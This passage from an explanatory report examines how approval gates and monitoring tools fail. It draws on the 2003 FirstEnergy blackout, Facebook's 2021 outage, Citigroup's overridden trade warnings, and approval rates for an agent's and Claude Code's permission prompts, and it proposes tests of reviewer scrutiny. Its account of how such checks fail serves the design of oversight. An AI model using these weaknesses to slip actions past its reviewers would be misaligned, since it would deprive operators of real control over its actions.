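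MISO also had a state estimator and contingency analysis, but the estimator wasn't producing results, and its model didn't include the loss of a different line, Stuart–Atlanta. After MISO entered that outage by hand, both worked again at 15:41. By then, FirstEnergy had lost a second major line, and it lost a third in the same minute.

FirstEnergy's alarms stopped shortly after 14:14, and nothing warned the operators of the failure. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly switched off, the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because the control room's tools showed no such event. At 15:08, technicians restarted the server, and its diagnostics showed every program running. The alarms were still frozen, but the technicians didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

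A grid gate must not rely on missing or old data. It also needs to test whether its tools produce correct results, because a program can be running but not working correctly. For instance, an operator could send a test event through the alarm system every few minutes and confirm that it arrives.

Even a gate with perfect measurements could have missed the first failure. The line was carrying only 44% of its rated power when it touched a tree, so comparing its load with its rating would have shown a wide safety margin. FirstEnergy's ratings for many lines also assumed a cooling wind of 6.3 feet per second, but the wind at some places near Akron was between 0 and 2 feet per second that afternoon. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed the line failures on overgrown trees, not overheating.

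### Facebook's faulty audit tool

On 4 October 2021, a command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. The command was supposed to measure spare capacity on the network between them during routine maintenance. Facebook (2021) says its audit tool should have stopped the command but failed to because of a bug.

Another automatic response then made the outage worse. The servers that help other computers find Facebook could no longer reach the data centres, so they stopped announcing the routes that other computers used to reach them. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the exact command, tool and bug remain uncertain, and a company spokesman declined to add anything. We therefore cannot tell whether the tool checked the command's form, its permissions or its predicted effects.

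The incident shows that a gate can fail on the type of command it exists to stop. A firm can look for such failures by regularly sending dangerous commands to a test copy of the gate and checking that it rejects them. The firm can also use separate software to limit how much of the network one command can affect, so that an error in the main gate is less likely to disconnect everything at once.

### How carefully people approve requests

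AllPath's operator approved 68 of the 72 proposals and orders he decided on (94%). Anthropic reported a similarly high rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, and neither figure measures how carefully people read the requests. AllPath's chat proposals came from conversations with the operator, who may already have agreed with them. He rejected two of six nightly proposals but only one of 54 chat proposals, though six is too few for a reliable comparison.

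The Citigroup case is clearer evidence of approval without scrutiny, because the trader overrode hundreds of warnings without displaying them. Reading all 711 would have taken 40 screens. The PRA concluded that traders could click through the warnings too easily for them to work well as a control. But the regulators' account covers one mistaken order and doesn't show how often traders overrode warnings on correct ones, though doing so every day would help explain the habit.

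A firm could measure how carefully reviewers check requests by adding requests with known errors to the approval queue and blocking them from running. The share that people approve would be the reviewers' unsafe approval rate. The test requests would have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who easily spots an absurd payment could still miss a wrong account number.

Neither AllPath nor any of the incident reports gives an unsafe approval rate or a false rejection rate for the automated gates, either. Zhang doesn't report how many orders the gate checked automatically or how many it blocked. The 11 rules that the operator removed can't provide a rate. If all 11 were mistakes, the code approved every one of them, but the operator may have removed them for reasons other than error.

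The closest figures from real use are still Anthropic's for the Claude Code gate, but that gate checks a programming agent's commands, not payments or trades. A payment or trading firm would need people to review a sample of both approved and blocked actions and record which decisions were wrong. Payzun and colleagues also recommend reporting the worst failures and the results for each category, because an average can hide a rare but severe error. For example, a gate that handled 9,999 orders correctly but approved Citigroup's mistaken order would have an error rate of 0.01%.
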